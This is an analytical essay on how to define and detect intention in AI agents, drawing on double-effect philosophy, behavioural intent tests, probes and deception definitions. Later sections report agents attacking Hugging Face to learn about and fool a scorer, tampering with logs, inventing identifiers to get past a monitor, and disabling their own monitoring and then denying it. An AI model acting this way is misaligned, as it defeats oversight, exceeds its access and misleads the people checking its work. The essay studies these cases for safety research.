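The agent's preferences are the same as before, so a reset is worth 9 in both models. The table gives the value of waiting.

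| What is guaranteed | Original model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Job on time | 10 | 10 |
| Records erased | 10 | Not a variable |
| Space freed | Not a variable | 10 |
| Records lost | Not a variable | 0 |

In the original model, guaranteeing the erasure makes waiting better than resetting, so the agent intends the erasure. In the split model, it intends to free the space but not to lose the records. The loss affects neither the job nor the agent's utility, so guaranteeing it in addition to other outcomes cannot make waiting more valuable. Any set of outcomes that includes the loss and passes the test would therefore also pass without it. The definition requires the smallest set that passes, so that set never includes the loss.

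The same proof works for any harm that one can separate from its useful side, unless the agent values the harm itself. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because no path leads from the loss to the agent's utility. The split model has the same structure as version A, with free space in place of a faster machine. The loss has changed from a means to a side effect, even though the disk, the agent and the job are the same.

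The split model draws a real distinction. Copying the records to another disk before deleting them would free the space without losing anything, so the two variables stand for results that can occur separately. Perhaps the split model is more accurate, and the agent in version B never intended the loss. But someone who reasons this way about every harm will find very few intended ones. Stuchlik (2021) explains the objection in *The Closeness Problem* as the claim that intentions are so fine-grained that in nearly any situation an agent need not intend harm.

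### Possible repairs

*Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* replies to Bennett that something has to produce the appearance of death. The terror bomber could have used holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose killing, so killing is part of his plan. Similarly, the agent in version B chose to free space by deleting the records. If we add a variable D for the deletion, with D = R, S = D and L = D, the agent intends the deletion, because guaranteeing it would free the space. But the agent still does not intend the loss, because the loss leads to nothing it wanted. The reply therefore shows that the agent intended to delete the records, but not that it intended their loss.

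Bennett also discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that people cannot intend one part of a result without the other unless they distinguish the two parts. On this view, an agent that never thought of free space and lost records separately intended both. This would help with some cases, but an agent that planned in detail would then count as intending less harm than a careless one. An auditor who asked the agent which part it had wanted might also introduce a distinction the agent had never drawn.

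Ashton's definition of oblique intent does not try to turn the loss back into a means. Suppose an agent does a with the direct intention of bringing about o, and x is a side effect. The agent obliquely intends x if at least one of two probabilities exceeds a threshold θ, which might be 95%:

Pr(x | a) > θ

Pr(x | a, o) > θ

The first probability covers a reset that is almost certain to destroy the records. The second covers attempts that will probably fail, such as the plane owner's unreliable bomb.

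Splitting variables doesn't get around this definition, because the probability of losing the records is the same whether or not the model also has a variable for free space. That makes the definition useful to a court. But it treats versions A and B the same, and it also covers the bystander at the lever, who knows that the man on the side track will almost certainly die. A rule against oblique intent would therefore forbid pulling the lever, which the doctrine was supposed to permit.

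Another repair would restrict which variables a modeller may separate, for example by allowing a split only if the agent could have brought about one result without the other. The explorers couldn't blow the man to pieces without killing him, so their excuse would fail. But suppose the agent in version B had a spare disk and didn't bother to copy the records onto it. It could have freed the space without losing them, so the rule would allow the split and count the loss as a side effect. Without the spare disk, the loss would count as intended. The rule would therefore favour the agent that could more easily have saved the records. It would also go wrong in version A if a reset were the only way to speed up the machine, because it would merge the speed with the loss and make the loss a means.

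One could instead ask what is physically possible, whether or not this agent could do it. This would separate the two results in version A, since machines can speed up without losing files, but it would always allow the split in version B. No rule of this kind has settled the matter. Stuchlik describes a criterion of closeness as extremely difficult to specify, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection is an unsolved dilemma.

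Chappell rejects the search for a measure of closeness. People who bury a time capsule intend to put a tin in the ground and to tell the people of 2350 about life today. They don't intend to provide loot for twenty-second-century thieves, although that description seems to lie between the other two. What counts as doing something depends instead on a shared understanding of actions, much as the meaning of a sentence depends on a shared language. Someone who cuts off a person's head intends to kill that person, whatever they tell themselves. By this standard, the agent in version B destroyed the records to make room, even if it said that it wanted only the space.

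This gives the natural answer for version B but is less reliable elsewhere. Chappell thinks no normal person would call turning the trolley an act of killing without some qualification, whereas Thomson thinks the bystander plainly kills the man. Moral judgments may also influence the shared understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe finding that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Someone who turned a trolley onto a man to spare a rare wildflower might seem to intend his death, while someone who did so to save five people would not. If people decide what counts as a means partly by deciding what is wrong, the doctrine can't use their answer to explain why an act is wrong.

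Engineers could still borrow the idea by writing the relevant conventions into the specification in advance. For instance, a specification could state that deleting the only copy of someone's file counts as destroying it. A model of version B would then need a single variable for deletion and destruction. The free space would depend on that variable, so the agent would intend to destroy the records. In version A the same variable would lead to nothing the agent wanted, so the destruction would remain a side effect. The result would not depend on whether the agent had a spare disk. However, somebody has to foresee the cases. This convention would not cover an agent that encrypted the only copy and lost the key, because that agent would not have deleted anything.

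### Whether intention makes an act wrong

These repairs are worth making for moral purposes only if an agent's intention affects what it may do. According to McMahan (2009), most moral philosophers once thought it does, but that consensus had dissolved over the previous forty years or so. Bennett thinks the moral principles people use in deciding what to do concern which acts are allowed and which reasons are good, not which intentions to have. In his view, intentions matter afterwards, when we judge how much to blame someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to T. M. Scanlon and others the similar view that intending a harm doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but can reveal a fault in the agent's reasoning.

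The running case gives this view some support. Suppose the job schedules treatment at a hospital, a delay would cost lives, and there is no time to copy the records. The agent in version A should reset the machine. It would be strange to tell the agent in version C to let patients die because it also intends to get rid of the records.

A defender can answer that the doctrine need not be absolute. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed that harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plans requires a greater benefit to justify it than harming them as a side effect. Saving the patients' lives would easily justify losing the records in either version. Such a doctrine would treat A and C differently only if the job were important enough to excuse the loss as a side effect but not as something intended. The agent in A could then reset the machine and the agent in C could not, although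 the colleague would lose the same records for the same benefit. That is still odd, but much easier to accept than letting patients die.

Defenders also argue that rejecting the doctrine would mean giving up many common moral beliefs. McMahan notes that many moral beliefs that have been fairly stable across time and cultures seem to presuppose that intention matters. Chappell's example is a government that refuses to pay a ransom, knowing that terrorists will kill their hostages. The doctrine helps explain why the government isn't responsible for the deaths in the way the terrorists are. A critic could reply that the terrorists killed the hostages and the government only failed to prevent it, which is a different distinction from the one between means and side effects.

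Critics can also keep much of the third condition without mentioning intentions. Whether the job needed the records gone is a fact about the machine, so a rule could forbid freeing space by deleting other people's files. This would separate A from B unless the agent was wrong about the disk. If it was, the critics would have to decide whether the rule covers what the agent did or what it was trying to do.

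Bennett also considers that if civilians survived the raid, the terror bomber would have a reason to bomb them again and the tactical bomber would not. He dismisses this difference because the doctrine is supposed to apply even when both bombers are certain that the civilians will die. An agent on a shared machine seldom has that certainty. If the reset in version B left the records in place, the agent would have a reason to delete them another way, but in version A it would have none.

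## Whether behaviour can show what an AI system intends

An agent's response to a failed reset might reveal what it intended, though a single successful reset doesn't. Ward and colleagues also assume that behaviour in altered circumstances can reveal an aim in their behavioural definition of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its policy.

### Fixing an outcome in advance

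The definition represents a system as a "policy oracle", a rule Γ that gives the policy the system would follow in any altered version of its environment. Let M be a causal model of the real environment, and let π be Γ(M), the policy the system follows there. As in the subjective definition, the observer chooses outcome variables Y and settings W, and fixes the variables in those settings at the values they would have under π. The system behaviourally intends those outcomes if two conditions hold:

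1. Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y_π|W), which means that fixing the outcomes changes the policy.
2. No smaller choice of Y, or of the sets in W, changes the policy.

The table shows what the agents in the running case would do, with the same values as before (10 for the job in versions A and B, 6 for the job and 4 for the loss in version C, and 1 subtracted for a reset).

| What the observer guarantees | Version A | Version B | Version C |
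|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Resets | Resets | Resets |
| Job on time | Waits | Waits | Resets |
| Records lost | Resets | Waits | Resets |
| Both | Waits | Waits | Waits |

Engineers could tell A from C by running a second copy of the job on another machine and showing the agent that the job is guaranteed to finish by six. The agent in A would then have no reason to reset, but the agent in C still would, because it gains 4 from the loss and resetting subtracts only 1. To tell A from B, engineers could guarantee the loss instead.

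A weak wish is harder to detect. As noted earlier, an agent in C that values the job at 9.5 and the loss at only 0.5 will wait once the job is guaranteed, just as in A. But suppose the engineers also reduce the penalty for a reset to 0.1. Resetting is then worth 9.9 and waiting 9.5, so the agent resets the machine even though the job is guaranteed. The agent in A would still wait. To find out whether a system wants a harmful result, it helps to remove every other reason for the act that causes it and reduce the penalty for that act to almost nothing.

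### When behaviour and intention coincide

Ward and colleagues prove that a system behaviourally intends an outcome if and only if it subjectively intends it, given two assumptions:

1. The system is robustly optimal. Under every possible intervention, it follows a policy that maximises its expected utility.
2. The system follows π instead of an alternative π′ only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

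The proof uses V(π) for the expected utility of π in the ordinary environment and V\*(π) for its expected utility once the observer has fixed the outcomes. The observer fixes them at the values π would have produced, so V\*(π) = V(π). The main condition for subjective intention is that V(π) ≤ V\*(π′) for some alternative π′.

Suppose that fixing the outcomes makes the system switch from π to π′. By the first assumption, π′ is now optimal, so V\*(π′) ≥ V\*(π) = V(π), which is the condition for subjective intention. Conversely, suppose that this condition holds. If V\*(π′) is greater than V(π), π is no longer optimal and the system must switch. If the two are equal, it switches by the second assumption. The same sets of outcomes therefore pass both tests, so the smallest sets are the same too.

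The second assumption rules out habit. If resetting carried no penalty in version A, guaranteeing that the job would be finished would make waiting and resetting equally good. An agent that kept resetting out of habit would not change its behaviour, even though it had intended to finish the job.

The test can work even though no real system is optimal under every possible intervention. The agent in the earlier example wrongly believes the disk is full, so inspecting the disk would not reveal its intention. If engineers instead tell the agent that someone else is about to erase the records, it will wait, because it expects the erasure to make room for the job. This change in behaviour correctly shows that the agent had meant to erase the records, even though waiting is now a mistake.

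This works only if the agent knows about the guarantee and believes it. If the agent in A doubts that the second copy of the job will finish, it will reset the machine anyway and look like the agent in C.

The definition also covers many systems. For example, a thermostat behaviourally intends to warm a room if it would leave the heating off when the room was sure to stay warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that anything that adapts may count as having intent under their definition, and think the definition is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

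### Tests on a game player and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues reported on an agent whose training levels always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing that the agent would get the coin had not changed its policy, so it apparently had not been trying to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course. On the original levels, both kinds of agent would have run to the same spot.

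The result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. In version C, guaranteeing the job doesn't change the agent's choice either, although the agent intends to finish the job. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that one should check every combination of outcomes and that this is infeasible.

Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user had no allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

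In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". Asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It kept hinting if the user suggested an apple, but agreed if the user had already suggested a banana. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get "monkey" first, so the test also identified getting the user to say "monkey" as a means to getting "banana".

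The apple makes the banana result more convincing, because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't responding to just any mention of food. The ambulance demonstration had no such control. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the user's age, would have helped show whether the advice changed for the reason Ward and colleagues suggest.

The last demonstration produced a doubtful result. When a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making something dangerous, it translated the text into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make the thing, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make the thing, since it refused once the user already knew.

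Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions' purpose until the user named it. It would then be like Louis, who didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and would not have intended to teach the user anything dangerous. Or it may have recognised the purpose all along, and the user's new sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case, it may have given the instructions intentionally.

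On both readings, the added sentence fixed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 believed or how much weight it gave to its aims. An intervention in a causal model leaves everything else alone, but nobody can guarantee that a sentence in a prompt will. A further prompt could have named the dangerous thing without the user's claim to know how to make it. If GPT-4 had still refused, the name would explain the refusal, and the inference about teaching the user would fail. But that result would fit both readings. Choosing between them would require knowing whether GPT-4 had recognised the instructions while it was translating.

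A system might also notice that it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with bad goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that served its goals. If the agent in version C suspected that the second copy of the job was a trap, it could wait, and the engineers would mistake it for the agent in version A.

### Different reasons for the same choice

The translation case is an instance of a general problem. A choice depends on beliefs and preferences together, so a change in one can hide a change in the other. Consider three agents that can reset the machine or wait:

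- The indifferent agent values the job at 10, is certain that a reset will destroy the records, and doesn't care.
- The careful agent also values the job at 10, but losing the records is worth −20 to it. It believes that a backup exists and puts the chance of a permanent loss at 5%.
- The hostile agent is the one in version C. The job is worth 6 to it and the loss 4, and it is certain of the loss.

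A reset subtracts 1 for each agent, so it is worth 9 to the indifferent agent, 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 8 to the careful agent, and 9 to the hostile agent. Waiting is worth 0 to all three, so they all reset the machine, and the records are lost if there was no backup.

Watching more resets of the same kind wouldn't help, because the careful agent's beliefs and preferences affect its decision only through the product 0.05 × 20 = 1. An agent that was certain of the loss but minded it only slightly, at −1, would value the reset the same. To tell the agents apart, the observer has to change something that affects them differently.

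| What the agent learns beforehand | Indifferent | Careful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Resets | Resets | Resets |
| There is no backup | Resets | Waits | Resets |
| The job will finish anyway | Waits | Waits | Resets |

If the careful agent learns that there is no backup, the reset is worth −11 to it, so it waits. The agent that minds only slightly would still reset. Guaranteeing the job then distinguishes the hostile agent from the indifferent one. Evidence about beliefs can help tell the agents apart without an experiment. If a log shows that the agent looked for a backup and found an entry that seemed to describe one, it is more likely to be the careful agent.

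Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study the same problem when they try to infer what reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues describe a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided that the agent sees its whole environment, acts optimally and adapts perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter can design those environments freely. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's model of the world and the actual world strictly limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals.

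### The intention quotient

Investigators who arrive after an accident may have little chance to run such experiments on the agent, but they may still have its policy and a good simulation of what happened. For these cases, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how close the agent's policy came to the best possible policy for bringing the event about.

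Let P_π(s) be the probability that the event happens if the agent follows its policy π from state s. Let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set could achieve. The intention quotient ρ and the scope of agency σ are:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

For example, suppose the best braking would reduce the chance of a collision to 10%, the most dangerous driving would raise it to 90%, and the car's own policy makes it 70%. The quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the scope is 0.8. If an icy road made a collision almost certain whatever the car did, the scope would be close to 0, and we could learn little about the car from the quotient. For a sequence of states, the scope is the average of the individual scopes, and the quotient is an average that gives more weight to states where the agent had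 more influence.

In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided the scope is at least 0.5. In all other cases, they generate similar scenarios and average the results until they reach a verdict or a limit on the number of scenarios.

In the case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocks the view, and the road is slippery. The simulation has about 120,000 states, and a probabilistic model checker computes the exact probabilities. To keep the comparison fair, the study excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

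On the original sequence, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so there was no verdict. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. With 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which was enough to find evidence that the car had tried to hit the pedestrian. They compared three driving policies in the same way:

| Policy | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
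|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The extra scenarios helped distinguish the three policies, which were hard to tell apart on the original sequence. The verdict on the second policy depends on the choice of thresholds.

But the quotient measures how strongly a policy promotes an event, and a policy can promote an event without aiming at it. In versions A, B and C, a reset makes the loss of the records certain and waiting prevents it, so the quotient and the scope for that event are both 1. By this measure, all three agents, including the one in A, show the strongest possible evidence of intending the loss.

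Adding scenarios would only partly help. If the job is going to finish anyway, the agents in A and B wait and the agent in C resets, so the quotient falls to 0 for A and B and stays at 1 for C. Separating A from B requires a scenario in which the loss is guaranteed. But then no policy can affect the loss, so the scope is 0 and the scenario gets no weight. The weighting that protects the car on an icy road therefore also discards the one scenario that would distinguish a means from a side effect.

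Cano Córdoba and colleagues recognise that not knowing the agent's beliefs is an intrinsic limitation, so they speak only of incomplete evidence. Their method also requires an accurate model of the environment and a policy written out for that model, which a neural network doesn't supply directly. The quotient could still help an investigator decide which accidents to examine more closely, since a low score with a high scope makes a deliberate attempt unlikely.

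### Adding the agent's own map

Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with an attempt to read the agent's beliefs. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square, one step at a time. The model saw the whole grid as text. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the task, rather than some accidental feature of the layout, guided its moves.

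The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key 67% of the time.

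These moves alone don't show why the model made them. It may have wanted keys for their own sake, or mistakenly believed it would need one. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

For the ordinary grids, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, but was worse at locating walls. The researchers then checked the model's moves against this reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with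 a wrong idea of where things were.

That figure probably overstates how many mistakes false beliefs explain. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move can match the map by luck. The map fitted 88.4% of mistakes in fairly open grids and 37.4% in mazes, where fewer moves are optimal. In most conditions, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed map, so the model can't have been working from exactly that map. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but it also made more moves count as correct.

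The researchers also looked for plans by using a decoder to predict the model's moves from its activity. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity just after the written reasoning and 42% of the time from activity before it, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, activity from before the reasoning gave better predictions, although the decoder got all five moves right only 7% of the time. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but longer sequences harder.

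None of this shows that the model used the map or the plan. To test that, the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity recorded on a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map did not change the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers replaced all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. The map is therefore good evidence that the model contained this information, but only weak evidence that the information guided its choices.

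In the running case, a similar probe might show whether the agent represented the disk as full when it reset the machine. That would help to distinguish A from B, but not conclusively. Engineers would still need an intervention to show that the agent reset the machine because of this representation and not because the machine was slow.

### Inferring a motive after a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* follows OpenAI's own report in describing the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the tasks. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* rejects this explanation because the agents had already found a way to work out the answers.

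The fullest account of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

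Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents could get the right answers in other ways, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An investigator who knew this, but not what the agents believed, might have concluded that they weren't trying to pass, since they ignored an easy way to do so and did something much harder. Their written reasoning lets an investigator understand the attack as an attempt to pass.

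The incident also contained something like the test Ward and colleagues propose. The agents already had the answers and attacked anyway, so getting the answers can't have been a sufficient reason for the attack. An agent might still have wanted a worked solution that would look legitimate to the scorer. METR considers this motive less important than wanting to learn about the scorer, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

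To compare the motives, METR had AI models examine 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
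| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The models also classified each agent's primary motive. For about 60% it was learning about the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or records of other attempts. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

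A wish to help other agents is also difficult to establish. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that others could learn from, and described this as altruistic. But several of them believed that the scorer would reject their answers anyway, so they had little to lose. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated, then decided that it might already have almost no chance of succeeding. Agents whose chances were still good would provide a better test. One that had proposed such an experiment removed its own version shortly before submitting, because it judged that the benefit did not justify the risk to its task.

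METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. It didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, but it sometimes made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. Some agents had also tampered with the record of their actions, although METR found only small and obvious cases and saw little interest in altering the written reasoning.

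Readers raised further objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One complained that the investigation covered only a few days and a fixed list of questions. The same reader noted that the investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity and apparently couldn't run ablation experiments, which remove a feature of the situation to see whether the behaviour changes. Another pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report.

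Despite these objections, there is good evidence that the agents were interested in the scorer. Their interest appears in their messages, their reasoning and the projects they worked on before the attack, and it explains why they continued after they had the answers. The split between 60% and 30% is much less certain, because a different model, or a person with more time, could easily have drawn the line elsewhere.

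Researchers could test the main finding with an ablation. They would put copies of the agents in a sealed environment with the same impossible tasks and tell them, truthfully, that nobody will check how they obtained their answers. If the original agents attacked to get past the scorer, most of the copies should submit their answers and stop. If the copies keep trying to break into other systems, the agents must have had some further reason. OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers, so for now nobody can run this experiment on the agents that did most of the damage.

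## What verified intentions would add to AI alignment

Companies that run AI agents mainly want to prevent events like the agents' attack on Hugging Face. One way to try is to check what an agent intends. They could also seek a guarantee about results or about actions. The table shows what each guarantee would mean in the Hugging Face case.

| Guarantee | What someone has to check | What could still go wrong |
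|---|---|---|
| The records will not be lost | The agent, the disk, the backups and everyone else who can use the machine | Some other harm that nobody thought to rule out |
| The agent will not reset the machine before copying other people's files | Every command the agent sends | The agent destroys the records with a different command |
| The agent does not intend to erase other people's files | The agent's beliefs, its preferences and the alternatives it had | The agent destroys the records as a side effect or by mistake |

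The colleague would choose the guarantee about results. Examining the agent isn't enough to give that guarantee, because disks fail and people delete things, and sometimes it isn't necessary. For example, if the machine copies every file each hour to a place the agent can't reach, the colleague loses at most an hour's work, whatever the agent was trying to do.

Software can enforce a guarantee about actions by blocking forbidden commands, but an agent can often reach the same result in another way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which agents handled customers' transactions under written rules. Even when a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After a block, they looked for other unsafe routes, such as making up user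 identifiers to get past an identity check. This is only one study, and the agents were probably just trying to finish their tasks, but it illustrates how an agent can keep pursuing the same aim after an action is blocked.

### Deception and manipulation

Deception, like spoofing, is hard to define without mentioning intention. A rule against causing false beliefs would also forbid honest mistakes, such as reading out a departure time from an old timetable.

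Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli gave a formal definition of deception in *Honesty is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to two small games. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

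As discussed earlier, "intentionally causes" means roughly that S would accept a different policy if something else guaranteed the decision. Belief also depends on behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed φ to be false.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack. It earns another 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only when it sees a retreat.

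Always defending earns the signaller 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. The honest policy of retreating when weak earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the target attacks whenever the signaller retreats. If something else guaranteed the target wouldn't attack, the honest policy would earn 3, so the signaller bluffs to prevent an attack. When the signaller is weak, the target behaves as though it had seen a strong opponent, but would have attacked if it had known the truth. The signaller doesn't believe it is strong, so all three conditions hold.

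The definition may be too broad, because S has to intend T's decision but doesn't have to intend T's false belief. Suppose the agent on the shared machine asks a colleague to log off so its job can run. The colleague agrees because she wrongly thinks her work is saved, and the agent knows it isn't. All three conditions hold, although she formed the belief by herself. Many people would say the agent should have warned her, but not that it deceived her.

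Manipulation is harder to define. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe it along four axes: incentives (whether influencing people would have increased the system's reward in training), intent, covertness (how far people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them) and harm. On their definition, a system has intent to perform a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.

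Carroll and colleagues support including intent in the definition of manipulation with the example of a system that is still learning and tries actions at random. One of these actions might influence a user covertly and harmfully, and training might reward it. A definition based only on incentives, covertness and harm would count this as manipulation, although the system did it by accident and may never do it again. The practical argument against including intent is that researchers don't agree on how to measure it or on how much of it manipulation requires, so a developer can't easily aim to reduce it. Laws also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

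Intent alone doesn't make influence manipulative either. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. That would include a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The definition of intent also applies to behaviour, not to its separate effects. A recommender that planned its suggestions to keep people watching would intend those suggestions, but the definition doesn't settle whether it also intended to addict them.

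### Predicting conduct and choosing a repair

Knowing an agent's intention may also help predict what it will do in untested situations. The two kinds of CoinRun agent behaved alike until researchers moved the coin, but anyone who knew which kind was trying to get the coin could have predicted the difference. Tests can't cover every situation an agent will meet, so this is probably the best reason to want to know its intentions.

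The same knowledge helps engineers choose a repair. Suppose they add a new command to the shared machine that restarts it without erasing anything and subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total, compared with 1 for resetting. In version A, restarting is worth 9.5 and resetting 9, so the agent switches to the new command. In version B, restarting doesn't free any space, so the agent still resets. In version C, the agent also still resets, because restarting is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and resetting is worth 9, including the 4 it gains from the loss of the records.

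The table shows what would happen to the records after this and other repairs.

| Repair | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a restart that keeps files | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Add more disk space | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Remove any wish to erase the records | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Add the restart and remove the wish | Kept | Lost | Kept |

Removing the wish isn't enough in version C, where the job alone justifies a reset. An agent that destroys files because it wrongly believes there is a backup needs accurate information about backups instead.

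In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One switched off alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages. The other removed a monitor so a program would match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't removed the monitor.

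OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if the agents were too zealous, but would do little if they were trying to avoid being watched. In that case, OpenAI would also have reason to doubt other evidence gathered by monitoring them.

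A rule that an agent must not intend to remove its monitor wouldn't distinguish an agent that wanted the program to match the reference version from one that wanted to avoid being watched. Even the first agent removed the monitor on purpose, as a means to getting a match. The two differ in their further aim, which engineers could test by repeating the task with a reference version that includes the monitor. An agent that wanted a match would then leave the monitor alone, while one that wanted to avoid being watched would still have a reason to remove it, though it might hold back if it suspected a test.

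The false denial raises a similar question. The agent may have wanted to stop the user from restoring the monitor, or it may have lost track of what it had done. Only the first would be deception. OpenAI can act before answering these questions. It says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable while it investigates why they might try.

### Designing an intention out

If engineers could rule out some intentions in advance, they might not have to discover what an agent intends. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path in its causal model runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training agents on objectives that lack such paths.

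Their method is meant for what they call delicate states, which are parts of the world that are vulnerable to deliberate influence and hard to write a good reward for. A person's political views are an example. A developer may be unable or unwilling to say which views a recommender should encourage, but can still want it not to use people's views to get clicks.

The agent therefore evaluates each action as if the delicate state would develop the way it would have under some default action. Apart from a constant, the objective for an action a is:

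U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

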